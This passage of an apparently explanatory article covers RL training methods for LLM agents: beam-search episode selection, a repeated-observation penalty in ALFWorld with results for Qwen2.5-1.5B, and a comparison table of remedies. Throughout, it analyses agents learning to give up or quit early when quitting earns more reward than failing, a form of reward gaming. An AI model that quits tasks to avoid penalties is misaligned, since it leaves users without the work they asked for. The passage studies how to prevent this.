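| Beam search | 38.3% | 52.3% |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Beam search generates about twice as many moves as ordinary sampling, but ordinary sampling with four times as many episodes reached only 45.2% with the larger model. Beam search also halved the number of updates the larger model needed, so the total training time was almost the same (2.05 hours against 1.99).

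The search depends on telling good positions from bad ones. In Frozen Lake, where the only reward comes at the goal, the search raised the larger model's success from 48.7% to 53.4%. When the program also ranked positions by distance to the goal and avoidance of holes, success reached 60.7%. Widening the search from two unfinished episodes at a time to 30 lowered success to 45.1%, probably because the chosen episodes were too unlike the model's own play.

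The search favours whatever earns the most reward, which could include quitting. Suppose a developer applied the simplest version to the imaginary puzzle and kept the best 16 of every 32 episodes. On average the 32 would include 1.6 quits and 0.6 solutions, and nearly all of these would be kept because both score better than failures. Quits would then make up 10% of the training data instead of 5%. The share of solutions would double too, but quits would still outnumber them by more than two to one. Djuhera and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because the agent can't quit in their version of Sokoban.

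### A penalty on repeated observations

Penalties can also help agents explore. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, where agents often get stuck in loops. Whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the episode, the agent loses one-fortieth of the reward for success. Every failed command in ALFWorld produces the reply "Nothing happens", so the agent is penalised for each failure after the first.

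Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by PPO with and without the penalty, keeping the other settings and the random seed the same.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training success at step 50 | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Training success at step 100 | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated observations at step 100 | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| Test success in familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Test success in new rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |

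The agent started repeating itself less before it started succeeding more, which supports the idea that better exploration caused the improvement. The test results come from the models at step 100. Each setting was run only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement also depended on the size of the penalty, since one-tenth of the success reward destabilised training and one-hundredth made no difference.

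Unlike a penalty for every move, this one can be usefully avoided by going somewhere new. The agent also had no way to end an episode early. At step 25, it succeeded in 11.4% of training episodes, which lasted 47 moves on average, and 63% of its observations were repeats. The penalties therefore came to roughly three-quarters of a success reward per episode, far more than the agent gained from succeeding. If it could have ended the episode at once for a return of 0, quitting would have scored better. By step 100, the average return was slightly positive, so quitting would no longer have had that advantage. In a task that lets the agent quit, a developer would be wise to phase this penalty in too.

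### What each remedy needs

These methods differ in what a developer has to supply, and most were tested on agents that learned slowly or not at all, rather than on agents that had learned to give up.

| Remedy | What it needs | Evidence on giving up |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations the model can imitate | Broader demonstrations reduced early stopping under partial credit; no test on the island |
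| Delaying a penalty or charging for quitting | A redesigned reward, and a way to recognise quitting | Tests on tool use and abstention; an uncontrolled comparison in the lava puzzle |
| Potential-based shaping | A measure of progress for every state | None, and no effect on GRPO's whole-episode advantages |
| Partial credit, then all-or-nothing reward | Tests that can give partial marks | None; tested on failure to learn |
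| POPE | Partial solutions and a model that can follow them | None; tested on failure to learn |
| TSR | A simulator that can try several moves from one position | None; tested on slow learning |
| Penalty on repeated observations | Observations that the program can compare | None; the agent had no way to quit |

Changing the reward is the easiest of these fixes for penalty avoidance, because it requires no new data and removes the incentive directly, but it doesn't teach the missing skill. Without the move penalty, an agent that solves 2% of its puzzles can learn from those solutions, but one that solves none still learns nothing.

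The choice between SFT and the exploration methods for that agent depends on what it lacks. Search can find a solution only if the model sometimes proposes the right next move. Partial solutions help a model that can understand and continue them. Qu and colleagues expect their approach to be insufficient when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and suggest the developer may then have to train the model on material drawn from the solutions.
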